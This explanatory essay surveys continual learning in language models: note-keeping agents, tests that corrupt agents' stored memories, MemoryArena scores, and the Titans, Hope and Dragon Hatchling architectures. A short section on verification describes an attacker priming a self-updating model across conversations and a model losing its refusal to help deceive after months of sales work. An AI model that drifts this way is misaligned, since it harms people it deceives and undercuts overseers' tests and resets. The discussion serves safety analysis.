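Both replies assume that the weights will change, so neither defends notes as a substitute for changing them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers such a defence without fully endorsing it. The argument is that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and models might likewise learn without changing their weights if they have large context windows, good retrieval and training in managing their own context. Context-Folding, one method for such training, teaches an agent to work on a subtask separately and keep only a short summary, which cuts the active context to about a tenth.

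### A correction on Monday and a new task on Friday

Suppose an online shop uses an agent that keeps notes. On Monday the manager asks for September's sales, and the agent adds up all the orders and reports €50,000. She replies that customers returned goods worth €6,000, so the right figure is €44,000. The agent corrects the report and saves a note.

On Friday she asks which customers have spent more than €1,000 this year, because they will get a loyalty discount. One customer placed orders for €800 and €400 and returned the second, so the correct total is €800. Depending on what it wrote down, the agent may repeat Monday's mistake, count €1,200 and give the customer the discount.

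| Saved on Monday | Likely effect on Friday |
|---|---|
| "September sales were €44,000." | None, even if the software retrieves it. |
| "Leave refunded orders out of sales reports." | A search may miss it. If the model sees it, it still has to realise that the rule applies to customer spending. |
| "Subtract refunds whenever you add up money from orders." | Prevents the mistake, if the software retrieves it. |
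| "Always ignore refunded orders." | Prevents the mistake, but will cause another when the warehouse asks how many parcels it shipped. |
| The full transcript | Includes the manager's reason and the corrected calculation, but takes up more of the window. |

Retrieval is a weak point because Friday's request mentions neither refunds nor reports. A typical system turns the request and every note into vectors and picks the notes whose vectors are closest in direction to the request's. If it picks three out of 300 notes, the refund note has to rank in the top three, ahead of any notes about customers and discounts.

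A correction carries over to a later session only if every step works, so the system can fail often even though each step usually succeeds. As an invented example, if the agent writes a suitable note 80% of the time, the software finds it 70% of the time and the model applies it correctly 80% of the time, the correction carries over in only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%, of cases.

A bookkeeper who had made Monday's mistake might start to distrust order data in general and also look for test purchases and duplicate entries. An agent could save that advice as a short rule too, but only if it drew the wider conclusion on Monday. If it saved the transcript, the model could still draw new conclusions from it on Friday.

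### Damaging the notes on purpose

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on two kinds of notes: raw experience, a step-by-step record of an earlier attempt, and condensed experience, the short lessons that a model draws from such records. They damaged one kind or the other before the agent read its notes. If the agent relied on the damaged notes, its behaviour should have changed.

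The experiments used 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion weights. The nine benchmarks ranged from factual questions and mathematics to web shopping and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating an object and putting it away. The agents ran on four existing systems, and the models' weights stayed frozen in all of them. ExpeL collects records and lessons from practice tasks in advance. Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory, which is for teams of agents, also use records and lessons but keep adding to them as the agents work. ReasoningBank gives the model only lessons.

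Zhao and colleagues damaged the records by deleting everything but the introductory line, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. They damaged the lessons by deleting the content, replacing some words with error codes, substituting irrelevant statements, or replacing everything with symbols such as "###". The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

| Model, system and task | Intact | Damage | After damage |
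|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, G-Memory, ALFWorld | 75.4 | Shuffled the steps in records of the agents' own attempts | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, G-Memory, ALFWorld | 78.4 | Swapped prepared example records for irrelevant ones | 47.8 |
| Same | 78.4 | Emptied the records of the agents' own attempts | 71.6 |
| Same | 78.4 | Replaced lessons with symbols | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL, HotpotQA | 53 | Damaged lessons in four ways | 47 to 56 |
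| Qwen3-32B, ExpeL, MuSiQue | 48 | Damaged records in three ways | 43 to 47 |
| Same | 48 | Damaged lessons in four ways | 44 to 47 |

GPT-5.2 solved 101 of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, but only 63 when its records were out of order. Qwen3-235B solved just one fewer task when all its lessons were replaced with symbols. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are collections of questions that require combining several facts. On MuSiQue, neither lessons nor records mattered much, probably because the model could rely on what it knew from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on HotpotQA changed little when its lessons were damaged and much more when its records were. With only 100 questions in each collection, a difference of a few points could also be chance.

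Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with nonsense made little difference. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text, regardless of its content.

The gap between records and lessons is probably smaller than the largest drops suggest, because a bad record can be worse than having no record. For example, an agent that imitates shuffled steps will do things in the wrong order. Qwen3-235B lost 6.8 points when its records were empty, though that test used different records from the one with the 30.6-point drop.

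A model can also be right to ignore a damaged lesson. In one example, the irrelevant lesson was "Literature contains various genres and styles." The genuine lesson it replaced was to look up a person's exact name if search results were ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. The results may reflect the poor quality of the lessons as much as the models' ability to use them.

Zhao and colleagues also blame vague lessons. They looked at cases in which an agent succeeded without its stored lessons but failed with them. In one, a user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. With the lessons, the agent typed the search terms but apparently never submitted them, and the page showed unrelated products. One lesson covered what to do when search results are incomplete or missing, so the agent told the user there were no such chargers. Without the lessons, the agent pressed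 Enter and found chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

They also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of the Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence at any layer, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, the larger ones solved more tasks but were just as insensitive to damaged lessons as the smaller ones, even though they had written those lessons themselves.

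That supports the critics' case, since it suggests that scaling alone won't fix the problem. But it isn't evidence of a design limit, because records and lessons both enter the model as tokens in the same context window. Attention can reach either, and the model can clearly use text from earlier sessions.

### Letting the agent decide when to look

A follow-up by the same group changed only when the agent reads its notes. Most systems insert them once at the start or again at every step. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead told the agent that it could consult past experience while reasoning. The software fetched relevant notes only when the agent wrote a special marker. They report that, in tests with seven models, this method beat both fixed schedules in nearly all settings.

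DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 91.8% of the ALFWorld tasks when it could choose when to read ReasoningBank's lessons. It solved 86.6% when the software returned nothing each time it asked for lessons, and 84.3% when the software supplied lessons at random moments. The content of the lessons did matter here, even though the model's weights were the same in all three conditions.

The group also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning under each schedule. After training, the version that chose when to read its notes scored 5.3 points higher than the one that read them at the start and 8.0 points higher than the one that read them at every step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training can strengthen this ability. But this comparison is between trained models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the schedule.

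Stronger models rarely looked up their notes. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 lookups per ALFWorld task with ReasoningBank, so any advantage it had over the fixed schedules must have come from not reading the notes. The lessons may have been of no use to these models, in which case skipping them was correct. Either way, the poor use of notes looks like partly a training limit and partly a deployment limit, because developers have rarely trained models to use notes and a different prompt already helps.

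### Scores across several sessions

ChatGPT has become better at remembering users, according to OpenAI's own tests. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. ChatGPT still gets about a quarter of the long-term cases wrong. The tests are about recalling a user's circumstances, which is easier than using earlier work to do later work.

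*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder ability with 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. For example, a shopper buys a camera and later needs a lens that fits it, or a mathematician proves a result that relies on earlier lemmas. Some agents received the full history of previous sessions. Others, all based on GPT-5-mini, had to retrieve material from a store. The table shows the percentage of tasks that selected agents completed.

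| Agent and memory | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full history | 12 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini, full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini, keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini, search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
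| GPT-5-mini, extracted notes (Mem0) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |

No system averaged more than 20%. The average gives the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks. If every task counted equally, plain keyword search would score highest, at about 11%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these scores do not measure the best current systems.

Retrieval was most useful in web search, where the sessions of a task run to more than 120,000 tokens on average. Keyword search raised GPT-5-mini's success rate there from 6% to 28%. In physics, replacing the full history with Mem0's extracted notes halved the model's success rate. When a task depended on exact earlier results, He and colleagues found that looking up the original text worked better than using condensed notes. This fits the finding that agents depend more on raw records than on lessons.

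Memory doesn't explain all the failures. The travel tasks average about 41,000 tokens, which fits in a modern context window, yet the agents with the full history still completed none of them. Each traveller's itinerary has 30 slots, and a single mistake makes the whole plan fail. Gemini 3 Flash met 62% of the individual constraints. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right product 79% of the time but got all six purchases right in only 12% of tasks. Even if each purchase had an independent 79% chance of being right, all six would be right only 24% of the time.

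MemoryArena attributes the rest to memory systems that lose important details and to agents that nobody has trained to query a memory or use the results. Both faults could be fixed without a new architecture. But MemoryArena doesn't test whether a frozen model with notes could keep building new concepts on earlier ones for years, so the critics' deeper objection from the previous section remains open.

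### The forecasts for 2026

The first section gave two optimistic forecasts from Anthropic. Amodei gave no date for his and based it on "some evidence" that he did not describe. Douglas expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, so his forecast can be checked. As of early October, no major developer appears to have publicly shown a widely used model that updates its weights from its users' sessions. The visible progress in commercial products has been in how they keep notes, as in OpenAI's new version of dreaming.

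Whether that fulfills Douglas's forecast depends on what "satisfying" means. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the new information without overwriting the old. By that standard, the forecast has not come true, with less than three months left. A user who only wants an assistant to remember her projects and preferences might say it has already come true.

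### Reading and deleting notes

People can inspect and remove notes written in plain language, which they can't do with changes to a model's weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release. If all the learning is in a text store, an operator can restore the tested model by emptying the store. Persistent memory in a form that people can't read, covered in a later section, would make this much harder.

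Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary doesn't include everything. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often but doesn't delete the original source.

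Reading the notes also doesn't show which of them affected an answer. ChatGPT can list sources below a response, but the list may be incomplete. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the short lessons, which are the easiest notes for a person to check, usually affected the agent's behavior least. Anyone looking for the cause of an agent's bad habit would also have to search the much longer records of its past sessions.

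## Hope: a network whose layers keep changing while it runs

Researchers at Google have designed a network called Hope that changes some of its own weights while it reads. By contrast, an agent that keeps notes never changes its weights, and nightly fine-tuning changes them only between sessions. Hope builds on Titans, the memory module from the first section.

### Fast weights and the Titans rule

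Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut wrote about fast weights in 1987, and in 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber used one network to program the weights of another. Slow weights come from ordinary training and stay fixed while the network runs. They turn each input into a key, a value and a query, which determine how the fast weights change. The simplest modern version is linear attention, whose fast weights form a matrix.

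Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replace the matrix with a small neural network and keep training that network while the model runs. As in other forms of parametric attention, the memory M should return the value v_t for the key k_t. The loss ℓ is the squared error, and the update is

S_t = η_t · S_{t−1} − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_{t−1} + S_t

The slope ∇ℓ is large when the memory's answer is far off, so surprising tokens change the memory most. θ_t sets the size of the step. S_t is a momentum term, which carries over a share η_t of the previous change. The decay α_t sets how much of the old memory is erased, and a value of 1 would erase all of it. The model computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the current token. To read from the memory, it passes a query through the small network without updating it.

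Suppose the memory is a single number m that returns m × k for a key k, so the slope is 2k(mk − v). The memory starts at 0 and receives the same pair twice, key 1 with value 4. The settings are θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

| Update | Memory returns | Slope | S | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 × (0 − 4) = −8 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 2 | 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 × (2 − 4) = −4 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 | 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8 |

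After two updates the memory returns 3.8, close to the right answer. Without momentum it would return 2.8, and without decay exactly 4.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni added momentum because people remember what follows a surprising event, even if the later moments are not surprising. The formula differs slightly, because it keeps writing the earlier event into the memory. If the second value had been 2, which the memory already returned, the slope would have been zero, but momentum would still have moved m to 2.8 and made the answer for the current event wrong.

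In their tests, though, removing momentum lowered accuracy on a long-text task from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing decay lowered it to 85.6%. Replacing the small network with a matrix had about the same effect as removing decay. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses the memory in reinforcement learning from recorded attempts, found that the version without momentum peaked only slightly lower in a maze task. The paper attributes this difference to one under-trained run, and the comparison averaged only two runs without momentum and five with it.

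Before release, ordinary training adjusts the slow weights so that the memory's updates help the whole model predict text. In effect, the model learns what to store. The version of Titans that did best on long texts splits the input into segments. It queries the memory with each new segment and puts the results in front of that segment, so that attention can read both. The output of attention then updates the memory.

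With 760 million weights and 30 billion training tokens, this version averaged 52.5% on eight tests, mostly of common sense, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. In the hardest version of a test that hides one item in 16,000 tokens of text, it found the item 95.2% of the time, while three recurrent designs never found it. That test did not include a transformer. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, describes the original results as hard to reproduce because there was no code and the paper left several design choices unclear.

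### Architecture and optimiser as one process

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues turn the Titans approach into a general theory. They claim that a network's architecture and its optimiser (the procedure that trains it) are the same kind of process running at different speeds.

As the section on the context window showed, linear attention closely resembles a step of gradient descent. The error in training corresponds to the value in linear attention, and the input corresponds to the key. One difference is that the error depends on the current weights, whereas the value doesn't depend on the current matrix.

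Momentum fits the same description, since it is a running store of recent slopes. Developers usually discard this store when training ends, which Behrouz and colleagues warn can make it harder for the model to learn new abilities if training resumes.

In their terms, the parts of a transformer in use update at only two speeds, with attention adapting to every token and the feed-forward weights never changing. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients remember their lives before an injury but can't form new long-term memories. They also treat pretraining as a kind of in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context.

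The algebra is correct for the simple cases, but it doesn't show that a network would benefit from speeds between these two. Rewriting attention as the solution to a small learning problem doesn't change what the transformer can do. The theory is useful only if it leads to better designs, and the main design it proposes is the continuum memory system.

### Blocks that update at different rates

The continuum memory system replaces a feed-forward network with a chain of several. Block i keeps its weights θ_i fixed for C_i tokens and then makes one update based on all of them:

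θ_i ← θ_i − Σ_t η_t · ∇L(θ_i; x_t)

The sum runs over the last C_i tokens, and L is normally the error in predicting the next token. If three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, then over a text of 16,384 tokens the fastest block updates 32 times, the middle one eight times and the slowest one twice. Each block uses the same weights for all the tokens between two of its updates, so the hardware can process those tokens in parallel.

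The fast block adapts and forgets quickly. Behrouz and colleagues expect the slower blocks to retain some of what it loses, and argue that this knowledge can later return to the fast block through the starting weights that the blocks learn together. But the slow blocks have limited room, so information that no longer recurs in the text will eventually disappear from them too.

Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In the paper, however, Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited capacity has to forget to make room for new information. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) credits Hope with postponing forgetting by moving knowledge into more stable blocks, but points out that this uses the same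 amount of the model's capacity. Its own approach is to consolidate knowledge between periods of use, by analogy with sleep.

Hope combines the chain of blocks with a more flexible version of Titans. The original Titans uses rules for producing keys, values and step sizes that are fixed after training, while Hope produces them with small memory networks that keep updating as the model reads. These networks also generate their own target values. Only the rule that produces queries stays fixed. A second version, Hope-Attention, keeps the transformer's ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward networks.

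### Language and retrieval scores

Behrouz and colleagues trained a Hope model with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, both from scratch. They trained the models for the retrieval tests on about 50 billion tokens. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. The version of Titans in these comparisons has no attention.

| Test | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
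|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests, 760 million weights | 50.1 | Not reported | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Average of eight tests, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | Not reported | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding one number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding one long identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Finding the right item among several keys in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
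| Recalling details from short texts (FDA) | 67.3 | Not reported | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Hope had the highest average score of the eleven designs on the eight general tests, at both sizes. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was also lower than the transformer's (14.4 compared with 17.9 for the larger models).

Hope's lead of 2.2 points at 760 million weights is less convincing than its lead of 4.6 points at 1.3 billion. A transformer of the smaller size, trained on 30 billion tokens, averaged 48.6% in the Titans paper and 50.1% in this one, which used a different mix of training text. That difference of 1.5 points is not much smaller than Hope's lead. Titans with attention also scored 52.5% in the earlier paper, so at this size Hope may be no better than a good combination of attention and memory.

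Hope is much weaker than a transformer at finding exact details, as expected given its fixed-size memory. Hope-Attention scores about the same as the transformer on these tests because it has the same cache, so the results give little evidence that the chain of blocks improves retrieval. In the attention-free Hope, removing the chain lowered accuracy on common-sense tests by only 0.8 points, while keeping the rule for producing values fixed lowered it by 3.0 points.

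Hope did best on BABILong, which scatters facts through very long texts and asks questions that require combining them. After fine-tuning for the task, it stayed above 90% accuracy at 10 million tokens, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, whereas GPT-4 failed between 128,000 and 256,000. But GPT-4 is an old model and wasn't fine-tuned for this test. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

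### Two new languages in one sitting

For most of the continual-learning tests, Behrouz and colleagues started from existing Llama 3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They made the feed-forward networks update at different rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The ordinary Llama models in the comparison got the same extra training, but their feed-forward weights stayed fixed while they ran.

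Some of the tests introduced new categories over time. The models had to sort customers' requests into 150 types, questions to a bank into 77, or short descriptions from Wikipedia into 70. The modified models were more accurate than ordinary Llama models with examples in the context, elastic weight consolidation (the penalty method from the section on forgetting), and a method that relies on a separate learner outside the language model. Behrouz and colleagues show these results only as graphs.

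The most interesting test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material. A model first learned one language at a time from text in its context and translated phrases into English. It then had to learn both languages, one after the other, before translating. The ordinary model did little better on this second task than its pretraining alone would allow. Each added level of memory improved the results, and the version with three extra levels nearly matched the ordinary model's results with one language at a time.

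Behrouz and colleagues call the ordinary model's failure catastrophic forgetting. That may be the wrong name, because attention doesn't overwrite its cache. If the lessons in the first language were still in the window, the model failed to use information it still had, much as the models on CL-bench did. Different training might then help an ordinary transformer too. Hope did better in this test, but that doesn't show that a model needs changing weights to do so.

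### What happens when the session ends

None of the reported experiments tests whether something Hope learns in one session helps it in another, because all the learning and testing takes place within one context or one continuous series of examples. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training, in which a model like Titans updates weights as it reads, as a form of in-context learning. They write that what such a model has learned "does not persist once the current context is removed".

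An operator could save the changed weights. For example, the online shop in the previous section could let Hope work through Monday's correction about refunds, save its fast and slow blocks, and restart it on Friday with an empty context window. If Hope then subtracted refunds from each customer's spending, and a copy that had not received the correction did not, Hope's weights would have kept something useful from experience. The shop would also have to check that Hope was still as good at its other work, and ideally continue the test for months.

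A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says Hope might fail this test because it has had the wrong training. Developers train models for long contexts on books, documents and unrelated texts joined together. Very little of this material shows someone failing at a task, getting feedback and doing better next time. A network like Titans might therefore be capable of crude continual learning but not have been trained to do it. If that is right, it lacks suitable training data, which an ordinary transformer would need as well.

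Later work has borrowed Hope's idea of combining memories that change at different speeds. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) gives each agent a medium-term and a long-term cache of earlier prompts and responses. The system could answer 47.7% of its 310 test prompts from these caches. Reusing responses saves computation, but it is closer to keeping notes than to changing the network's weights, as Hope does. No independent group appears to have reproduced Hope's main results.

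### The cost of separate weights for each user

Commercial services are affordable partly because one copy of the weights serves many people at once. Hope loses that advantage if each user's sessions change the weights differently. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the feed-forward networks have about 5.6 billion weights, which take up 11.3 GB at 16 bits each. If all of them can change, separate copies for a hundred users take up more than a terabyte, and updating them requires additional memory.

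This is less wasteful for very long sessions. The same model's cache reaches 11.3 GB after about 86,000 tokens and keeps growing, whereas the changed weights still take up the same space after 10 million tokens. Titans needs less storage per user than Hope because only its added memory differs between users. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that businesses might be the first to adopt such systems, with one set of weights per company, trained on its code and internal documents.

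### Verifying a model that keeps changing

Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in an interview published by IBM that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust". A model that keeps learning could treat two users differently, which makes it harder to secure and less consistent.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* extends the objection to safety training. Testers already have difficulty guaranteeing how a fixed network will behave on every input. If the inputs also change the network, testers would have to consider every sequence of earlier inputs as well. An attacker could use one conversation to prepare the model for the next. Even without an attacker, a model that refuses to help deceive people might stop refusing if months of work in sales led it to classify some deceptions as ordinary persuasion.

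The essay's answer is to rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring the model during use, limiting which weights can change, and investigating failures. Titans makes such limits fairly easy, since an operator can reset the memory module to its starting state and recover the model that passed the tests. In Hope, almost every weight can change, so the operator would have to restore nearly the whole network. Either reset also erases whatever the model has learned, so resetting works well for a model that starts fresh each day but doesn't address the objection, which is about models that keep what they learn.

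A developer could also use only shared updates, as OpenAI may do with users' chats, and test each new version before release. A company that wants its model to adapt to each customer could test every customer's version separately, but the amount of testing would grow with the number of customers. Testers would have to use each version's behaviour to infer most of what it had learned.

### A replacement or an addition

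The attention-free version of Hope is meant to replace the transformer, and it removes the growing cache. But Behrouz and colleagues write that its compressed memory should not outperform attention as models and training data grow, if both use a memory of the same form. Their retrieval scores are consistent with this, although the largest Hope model trained from scratch had only 1.3 billion weights.

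Hope-Attention builds on an existing transformer, keeping its attention and starting from its weights, but changes how the feed-forward networks behave in use. Behrouz and colleagues describe the ordinary transformer as a special case of their memory system, with a single block that never updates. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans, which would also build on an existing line of models.

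*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) goes further in this direction and treats long texts as a problem of continual learning "rather than architecture design". Its model continues next-token training on whatever it reads, and pretraining prepares its starting weights for this. At 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention and predicted text better. But prediction was measured by average error, which doesn't show whether a model can still find one exact detail.

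The barrier between a transformer's context and its weights is therefore partly a deployment limit and partly a training limit, not a design limit. Behrouz and colleagues moved information from the context into the weights within a session while leaving attention unchanged, but they had to change how the network runs and train it on another 15 billion tokens. The growing cache is harder to remove, because the version of Hope without it loses much of the transformer's exact recall.

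## Dragon Hatchling: an architecture offered as the transformer's successor

Pathway, the company whose list of three bottlenecks appears in the first section, wants developers to replace transformers with its own architecture, Dragon Hatchling (BDH), rather than extend them as Hope-Attention does. Pathway claims that transformers have "no continual learning, no persistent memory, and no latent reasoning", and says that people can interpret BDH's inner workings directly. The company's home page, *The Post-Transformer era starts here*, describes BDH as an architecture that "remembers, reasons, and improves itself over time".

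Pathway's commercial interest matters more here than it did for its diagnosis of transformers, because the company measured most of the results itself and has disclosed less as its claims have grown. It published equations and code for its 2025 language model, but has not disclosed the dimensions, exact update rules or training recipe of BDH-CQ, its 2026 reasoning system. Pathway also prompted some of the favorable coverage. The newsletter *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* calls the cost of running BDH-CQ "the most interesting cheap number in AI right now", and discloses that Pathway sent it materials in advance but did not pay for the coverage.

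### Neurons and the connections between them

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of n artificial neurons, usually tens of thousands. Each neuron's activity is zero or positive, and only about 5% of the neurons are active for any one token. Training sets one group of connections between the neurons, and these stay fixed while the model runs. A second group, the state σ, contains the model's fast weights, which start at zero and change with every token.

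The state changes by a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when activity in one leads the other to fire. Every token passes through several layers. In layer l, x_l is the pattern of active neurons and y_l is a second, sparser pattern:

x_l = x_{l−1} + max(0, G_x · y_{l−1})

y_l = max(0, G_y · σ_l · x_l) ⊙ x_l

σ_l ← u · (σ_l + y_{l−1} · x_lᵀ)

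In the first line, the fixed connections G_x activate more neurons. In the second, signals travel from the active neurons along the connections in σ, and then along another fixed set, G_y. The symbol ⊙ multiplies neuron by neuron, so a neuron can be active in y only if it is also active in x. The third line is the Hebbian update. For the connection from neuron j to neuron i, it amounts to

σ(i, j) ← u · [σ(i, j) + y(i) · x(j)]

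The product is zero unless both neurons are active. In the simplest version, u is a number slightly below 1 that makes old connections fade.

Suppose three neurons stand for Anna, vets and pilots, and u is 0.9. The network reads that Anna is a vet, then an unrelated word, then that Anna is now a pilot. To keep the example short, each fact takes one step.

| Step | Active in x | Active in y | Anna → vet | Anna → pilot |
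|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna is a vet" | Anna, 1 | Vet, 2 | 0.9 × (0 + 2) = 1.8 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | None | None | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 0 |
| "Anna is now a pilot" | Anna, 1 | Pilot, 2 | 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.46 | 0.9 × (0 + 2) = 1.8 |

The other seven possible connections stay at zero. The next mention of Anna sends a signal of 1.8 towards "pilot" and 1.46 towards "vet", so the outdated job is still almost as strong as the new one. The update is a form of linear attention, with x as the key and query and y as the value, so it adds the new fact without correcting the old one. Kosowski and colleagues write that developers could add selective forgetting, but the basic version relies on fading.

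### How large the state is

With 32,768 neurons, σ would have about 1.07 billion entries per layer. BDH-GPU, the version that Pathway trains, avoids storing them by first compressing y from n numbers to d, usually 256. Each layer then stores n × d numbers, or 8.4 million here.

The model's trained part consists of three matrices of the same size, with 25 million weights in total. All layers share these weights, but each layer has its own state. With the six layers in Pathway's published code, the state has about 50 million numbers, twice the number of weights.

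This state doesn't grow with the text, but it is large from the start. If a BDH with 70 billion weights kept the same proportions, its state would take up 280 GB at 16 bits per number. The cache of Llama 3 70B, the example transformer from the section on the context window, reaches that size after about 850,000 tokens. For a short chat, BDH would need far more memory per user than Llama. Over a working year of 12.5 million tokens, it would need about a fifteenth as much as Llama, provided the fixed state could still hold what mattered.

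Kosowski and colleagues estimate that a layer of n neurons can distinguish between √n and n facts, ignoring slower-growing factors. For 32,768 neurons, the range is about 180 to 33,000, depending on how similar the facts are. They also found that old signals must fade, or noise from stale text overwhelms the model. Like other linear-attention designs, BDH removes the growing cache but has difficulty with exact recall over long periods.

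### Matching GPT-2

The 2025 paper compares BDH with transformers based on GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019. Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH rivals these transformers on language and translation at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, with the same training data. In the translation test, the version that matched the transformer at every size had extra gates controlling its state and output. Kosowski and colleagues say the code listing in the paper is enough to reproduce their results, but it contains only the plain version, without those gates.

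The result shows that BDH works as a language model at small sizes. But the comparison measures average prediction, and a model can do well on that while being poor at finding exact details, as Hope was.

An outside developer has confirmed that the public code works. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes training a BDH with 25.3 million weights on 100 million bytes of Polish text. The model's final loss was 1.41, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely bytes at each step. The developer thinks Pathway's work is worth watching, but calls this model "a working baseline, not a frontier language model".

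### Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1

Pathway's later claims are harder to check because its public repository, described in *Baby Dragon Hatchling*, contains the implementation from the 2025 paper but not the systems that produced the later scores.

| Claim | Who measured it | Does the public code reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches GPT-2-style transformers | Pathway | Only in part, because the published listing lacks the extra gates |
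| Single connections track one concept | Pathway | The code can train a suitable model, but the analysis needs further code |
| Solves 97.4% of Sudoku Extreme | Pathway | No |
| Scores 29.5% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Pathway, then two outside co-authors | No |
| Scales like a transformer from 1 to 600 billion weights | Pathway, without published data | No |

The Sudoku system repeatedly refines a picture of the grid until the numbers fit, without writing a chain of thought. An ordinary computer program can also solve any Sudoku, so the score is interesting only as evidence that a network can learn to satisfy many constraints at once. It does not show that the network can reason about other problems.

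In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning system in more detail and test it on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input has two panels, and the solver must mark the cells that are filled in both.

BDH-CQ first reads K examples one at a time and updates a memory S. It then works on the new grid x* in a separate workspace H:

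S_t = U(S_{t−1}, example t)

H_0 = E(x*, S_K)

H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)

After R rounds, the system converts H_R into a finished grid. More rounds of reasoning seem to help. In one comparison, the score rose from 21% at low effort to 27% at medium and 29.5% at high.

The system has 150 million weights and solved 118 of the 400 public tasks, with two attempts allowed at each. Unlike two earlier small solvers, HRM and TRM, it did not train on the examples from the tasks it was tested on, so its score is better evidence of learning from context than theirs. Its small size is not unusual on this benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that CompressARC reached 20% with 76,000 weights, though it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

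The main selling point is the cost of $0.0007 per task, calculated from 0.85 seconds on a chip rented at $3 an hour. Pathway compares this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its low-effort setting, which scored 34.2%. *Introducing BDH-CQ* puts Luna's cost at 57 times as much, while the press release, Pathway (2026), puts it at 11 times as much after an OpenAI price cut.

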